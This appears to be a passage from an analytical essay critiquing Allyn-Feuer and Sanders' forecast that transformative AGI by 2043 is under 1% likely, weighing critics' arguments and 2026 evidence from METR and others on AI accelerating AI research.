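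The paper's forecast for 2100 suggests that faster-than-human learning is not always necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders omit the step from that forecast because an AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 would have plenty of time to train. An AGI invented in 2028 could also have enough time before 2043 if it needed ten years to learn a job. Another commenter noted that once one AI has learned a skill, its developers can copy the skill to all the others, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school. The step matters only because training has to finish before the deadline, but its title in the table sets the stricter condition that AGIs learn faster than humans.

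Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to set any step they consider unnecessary to 100%. Doing so, with the other numbers unchanged, gives these results:

| Steps set to 100% | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Faster learning, chips and power | 2.2% |
| Running costs, robots | 4.2% |
| Running costs, robots, chips and power | 9.0% |

The last row includes only the two software steps and the five derailments, and its probability is still slightly below the judges' lowest estimate of about 10%.

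Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend the longer list by citing the contest's "nearly all" requirement. They write that even half of all work would not count. Sanders said he would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled the world's economic output.

Christiano thought the definition focused on the wrong thing. He argued that there will probably always be some task that AI cannot do, just as there are tasks that humans cannot do, and that neither limit is a good guide to overall economic impact. But he accepted that Open Philanthropy had chosen the question. Under its definition, running costs clearly matter, and so do robots, since much valuable work is physical. The 4.2% in the table is therefore a forecast of something easier than the contest's AGI.

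The case for the chip step is weaker. The definition describes AI that people *can* train to do these tasks, which need not mean that it already does them everywhere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read it as requiring deployment at scale and estimate the chips needed for AGIs to do 10% of the world's work. Someone who reads the definition literally could drop most of this requirement, though not the chips needed for training.

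### Shocks that speed things up

Sanders repeatedly asked critics to name routes the list had missed. He and Allyn-Feuer had kept the steps general to fit many kinds of AGI. They had also considered one alternative in detail, a technology that replaces the transistor. They put its chance of arriving in time at about 0.3% by multiplying a 20% chance that it is invented, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that it is scaled up.

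The list also has five steps for events that could delay AGI and none for events that could hasten it. One commenter gave the example of a war over Taiwan. The harm it might do has its own step, but any boost to AI would have to be included in the other steps. The commenter guessed that an invasion had perhaps a 20% chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the invasion happened by about 2030.

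Ngo proposed a more symmetrical model. Alongside derailments he included "rerailments", equally extreme events that put the world back on course for transformative AGI by 2043. His three examples were an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligent AGI that supplies key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each has a 5% chance of rescuing a world that is off track, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

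1 − 0.95^3 = 14%.

The paper's numbers put 99% of worlds off track and give the remaining 1% a 38% chance of avoiding derailment. The new forecast is

0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% = about 14%.

That is more than thirty times the original 0.4%. If each rerailment has a 1% chance instead, the forecast is about 3%. For the forecast to stay below 1%, each of the three chances would have to be below about 0.2%.

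Ngo chose the 5% to show how sensitive the forecast is, and did not derive it from evidence. He made the rerailments as similar as he could to the derailments, for example by matching a depression with an economic boom. His formula also assumes that a rerailed world can't be derailed. If wars and regulation threaten it as much as any other world on track, the 14% falls to about 6% and the 3% to about 1.5%.

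He also raised a larger problem himself. On the paper's numbers, worlds on track for transformative AGI by 2043 are probably only just on track, while the others often miss that date by decades. A small delay can therefore make an on-track world miss the deadline, but a small boost will not be enough for most of the others to meet it.

Sanders's quick guess of 3% by 2053 implies that only about 2.6% of worlds miss the 2043 deadline by ten years or less, so a 14% chance of a shock that brought AGI forward by ten years would raise the forecast only to about 0.8%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give a 41% chance by 2100, which implies that 59% of worlds miss the deadline by more than half a century. Ngo's 14% therefore depends on shocks that bring AGI forward by decades, which probably means AI that can automate much of research.

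Christiano agreed that disruptions usually slow technology down, but noted that they also add uncertainty, which tends to raise very small probabilities. If the arrival date of transformative AGI followed a bell curve with 0.4% of its area before 2043, making the curve 50% wider without moving its centre would raise that share to about 4%.

Most of these events would not let the world skip any steps. A race to build AGI would still need algorithms, chips and robots, but it would make success at each more likely. In principle, the original ten probabilities could already include such events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make some allowance for them, such as a 5% chance that wafer production could grow by 85% a year for fifteen years if AGI needed it. Adding the full effect of an investment boom would therefore count part of it twice. But Sanders admitted that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly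 given these scenarios any probability. He said that doing so would lead to much higher numbers and was "very reasonable".

### Counting scenarios

In an appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks. They compare the question to rolling a 20-sided die weighted in an unknown way. Before learning more, most people would give any one face a 5% chance, not 50%. They then list 20 scenarios without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests a neutral starting point of 2 in 22, or 9%.

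But unlike a die, which has a fixed number of faces, the future can be divided into as many scenarios as a writer likes. Three of the 20 failures involve war and two involve pandemics, so merging each group into one leaves 17 failures. Adding Ngo's race and his investment boom brings the successes to four. Without any new evidence about AI, the same method then gives 4 in 21, or 19%, which is well within the judges' range.

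Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a list of 20 successes and two failures would support a starting point of 91% equally well. They write that they only wanted to challenge the assumption that 0.4% must be more extreme than 20% or 50%, and that modest point is fair. But they also claim that there are many more paths to failure than to success, and that this implies low odds. We can't infer the odds from the number of paths without a probability for each, since one broad success could be more likely than 20 narrow failures combined.

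Critics who list alternative routes can make the opposite mistake, which a post on the Effective Altruism Forum calls a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If no two routes can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

Ten such routes with a true probability of 1% each add up to 10%. Someone who gives each route 5%, because that still sounds cautious, gets 50%. The post adds that people rarely do this sum explicitly, and more often just call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate unstated. Ngo did state his numbers, which makes the danger easy to see. It is hard to say what evidence would distinguish a 5% chance of a decisive AGI race from a 1% chance, but giving all three of his rerailments 5% instead of 1% raises the forecast from 3% to 14%.

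## Would early AI speed up the later steps?

One of Ngo's three rerailments was an expensive AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs. Several other commenters thought such help wouldn't require a rare event. In their view, AI well short of transformative AGI could already do research on algorithms, chips and robots, so success at an early step would make the later ones more likely.

Christiano argued that people can do research and development after about 20 years of experience, so an AI that learned only as efficiently as a person but ran ten times as fast would need two years. If it existed by 2030, it would have more than a decade left to work on cheaper computing and better robots. Another commenter wrote that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had missed "a general factor of progress, where progress leads to more progress". A third asked why the running-cost step was only 16% likely in a world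 that already had AGI algorithms and faster-than-human learning, since such an AI could probably find ways to make itself cheaper. The commenter cited AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that had just discovered faster sorting algorithms.

If these critics are right, the forecasters made the first error Yudkowsky describes when they estimated 16%, because they pictured human engineers doing work that AI would be doing by then. Sanders told Christiano that the rate of AI self-improvement was probably their biggest crux, and that if it was high, the paper's conditional probabilities would look "too low and too independent". Christiano agreed with him.

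### The authors' reply

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did assume some acceleration. Sanders wrote that only extrapolating past trends would be "a big blunder", and that their forecasts have AGI and its forerunners speeding up both progress and investment. But they expected the effect to build slowly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* they rank acceleration by AI second among the uncertainties in their forecast for chip production, and they point out that steam, electricity and computers also helped advance themselves without causing a sudden explosion in progress. Steam engines drained the coal mines that fuelled them, for instance, and engineers use computers to design chips. This is a fair precedent for tools that help inventors, but a weaker one for a technology that might do the inventing.

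Sanders also noted that AGI cannot speed up its own arrival by helping to build the chips needed to train it. Only earlier AI systems can help with that, and he expected them to speed things up about as much as better computer tools already had.

His example was OpenAI, which he put at about 400 employees. If AI did half their work, they could do the work of 800, which he called great but not "path-breaking". The company would spend more on the cheap automated half, but returns would diminish, and the tasks that AI did badly would delay everything else. Even if labour became free, the researchers would still need chips to run experiments.

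He then imagined human-level AGIs that cost as much as people. Companies could already hire millions more clever people to do AI research but don't, so he concluded that willingness to spend limits research more than a shortage of talent does. He admitted that this was a big simplification, since developers could copy an AGI and rapidly improve it. The commenter answered that an AGI costing as much as a person would be three or four times as productive just from working around the clock, and that AI able to do half of all work cheaply would attract enormous investment.

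Sanders accepted that AI would have immense economic value. But if research is an even mix of labour and capital, he wrote, a fourfold rise in labour productivity may still not change much. Economists often describe such a mix with a formula called Cobb–Douglas:

pace of research = (labour)^0.5 × (computing power)^0.5.

Quadrupling labour while computing power stays fixed doubles the pace. Suppose that AI does a share of the work at no cost in human time, and people spend all their hours on the rest:

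| Share of work automated | Effective labour | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 times |

Sanders is right about the half-automated lab, but the critics are right that the speedup becomes large as the share of unautomated work shrinks, even with no extra chips. Sanders expected the last tasks to be hard to automate, because driving and radiology had both proved harder than people had thought.

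Sanders gave training in the real world as another reason for slow progress. Companies rarely hire a chief executive with under two years' experience, however many books the candidate has read, because the job depends on relationships and judgement that take years of practice. An AGI could learn quickly from reading or simulation, but more slowly where feedback is rare, expensive or delayed. But Sanders also said AI could get around this by first becoming excellent at AI research, using that to become excellent at many other tasks, and then transferring what it had learned to a task like teaching children to swim without any of them drowning. Critics make the same argument, and the paper's 40% estimate for faster learning has to include the chance of this happening.

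### What ten extra years would be worth

A commenter asked whether an expensive AGI would help to overcome the remaining obstacles within ten years or so, and whether the forecast therefore rose steeply after 2043. Sanders guessed 3% by 2053, "without much thought". He pictured the probability following an S-shaped curve and thought that the twenty-year mark might fall just before the steep part.

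His guess allows a rough estimate of how much acceleration would raise the forecast. If everything ran one and a half times as fast as he and Allyn-Feuer had assumed, the twenty years to 2043 would hold thirty years of progress, and the forecast would rise from 0.4% to 3%, the figure for 2053. If everything ran twice as fast, those years would hold forty years of progress, and the forecast would rise to the figure for 2063. Interpolating between that 3% and the 41% for 2100 puts the 2063 figure at roughly 5% if the probability grows by a constant percentage each year, and 11% if it grows by a constant amount.

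Speeding up "everything" would be hard, though, because faster research speeds up software much more than chip factory construction or real-world data collection.

### Progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the critics' argument is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data.

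METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

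This evidence bears mainly on the steps for algorithms and faster learning, and it is unusual because METR attributes the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

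Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at roughly twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it, but Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a securities filing in early November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said only that it was "plausible" that the models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold.

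Other measurements show rapid progress without identifying AI as the cause. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Earlier in the year, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* raised the possibility that a similar pace, doubling every 3.5 months, was temporary and would slow significantly in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed noticeably by November.

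A change in training methods explains at least some of the longer trend. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability had sped up since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models are a better algorithm, so they are evidence in favor of the algorithms step, which the forecast put at 60%, but human researchers could have invented them without help from AI.

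### Labour, computing power and money

Researchers have since made Sanders's 400-person example more exact. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

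In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa asked what eight times the code would mean if coding had taken up half of a researcher's time. Suppose first that coding and other work are needed in fixed proportions. Even if coding became free, researchers could at most double the time they spent on everything else, so they would have use for only twice as much code. This is the same limit as Sanders's 400 people doing the work of 800. Eight times the code therefore suggests that the other work is not such a strict bottleneck, unless much of the extra code has little value. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, the gain in a researcher's total output is

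8^0.5 = 2.8 times.

Kwa treated every line as equal in quality to older code, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. A LessWrong commenter suggested that teams might now test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. But according to METR's February 2026 progress report, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while newer ones appear to speed them up.

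Cotra worked backwards from the doubling of overall progress to the labour needed to produce it. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Because it was uncertain how much AI contributed, she used a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' output must increase by the square of that figure, a factor of 4 to 9. She raised this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find, and noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

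Kwa's 2.8 and Cotra's 10 are closer than they look, because Kwa counted only coding. Under Cotra's assumptions, and ignoring that ideas get harder to find, 2.8 times the labour would speed up algorithms about 1.7 times and overall progress about 1.4 times, which matches METR's estimate when it included all developers. Either figure would mean AI has a large effect well before it can do all the work of a researcher. Sanders had imagined a fourfold gain, but from AI that could replace people entirely.

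A doubling is still far short of the extra orders of magnitude he had ruled out, but it surprised other observers too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. For 2043, whether the speed-up keeps growing matters more than its present size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains would lead to superintelligence within a year. Sanders's objection applies fully to that extrapolation, since the remaining human tasks and the supply of chips could each slow those gains.

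Sanders's claim that capital is the constraint has found support from Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli used a model with almost equal weights:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Progress runs four times as fast if labour and research compute both quadruple, but only 2.1 times as fast if labour alone does. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. His argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, so figures for its actual research compute could change his estimate. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing such figures,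 along with the share of research that AI performs.

The extra compute still supports the feedback argument, though, if the company bought it because AI had become more useful. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more chips, so the willingness to spend that Sanders treated as a limit has grown with AI's abilities. His critic predicted this investment effect, which helps the step on chips and power as well as the software steps.

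### Robots, chip factories and self-driving cars

METR's evidence concerns well-specified tasks on computers. It shows nothing directly about how fast AI can help companies build robots, chip factories or power stations, and these steps limit how far faster software research can raise the forecast. Suppose that AI research made the first three steps certain: the algorithms, faster learning and running costs below $25 an hour. With the other numbers unchanged, the forecast would be

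0.60 × 0.46 × 0.38 = about 10%.

That would be 26 times the published figure, but would only match the contest judges' lowest estimate. For the estimate to go much higher, AI would have to speed up the physical steps too, or make them easier. Better algorithms could help by reducing the number of chips needed, and more capable AI might get more out of existing robot bodies, as Christiano argued. Sanders did not expect the world to move away from semiconductor transistors in less than 15 years, even with a superhuman AGI.

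Self-driving cars are one physical technology for which Sanders named in advance what would change his mind. In 2023 he was regularly riding in robotaxis in San Francisco and thought they were on track for wide use across the United States by 2030. He listed several outcomes:

| Outcome | How it would change his view of AGI |
|---|---|
| Robotaxis still struggle with crowded car parks and rare situations in 2030 | Less likely |
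| They are common across the US by 2030, but rare worldwide, as are self-driving private cars | No change |
| They beat humans on a wide range of driving measures by 2030, beyond crash rates | More likely |
| They learn new areas, signs and rules quickly by 2030, with rapid expansion across all countries | Much more likely |
| Most cars and trucks are still not self-driving in 2043 | Much less likely |

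The 2030 tests are mostly relevant to the 40% estimate for faster learning. Sanders already expected robotaxis to spread from one American city to the next, so that would not change his view. Quick expansion into countries with different road rules would change it, because it would show that cars can learn a new environment without years of local data. That expansion alone would not show that AI had done the engineering.

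Sanders gave a 75% chance that a tourist would still outdrive a self-driving car in an unfamiliar city in 2030. Christiano gave perhaps an 80% chance of human-level self-driving within ten years, by 2033, so both forecasts could be right. Christiano had already lost one bet on self-driving. In 2017, his middle estimate was that the public would be able to hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one, depending on whether Phoenix counts.

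Neither Allyn-Feuer nor Sanders appears to have published a revised forecast since 2023, or a bet on the 2043 question. During the original debate, Sanders said that he was "pretty open to updating higher" on faster learning and that Allyn-Feuer was somewhat more pessimistic about that step.
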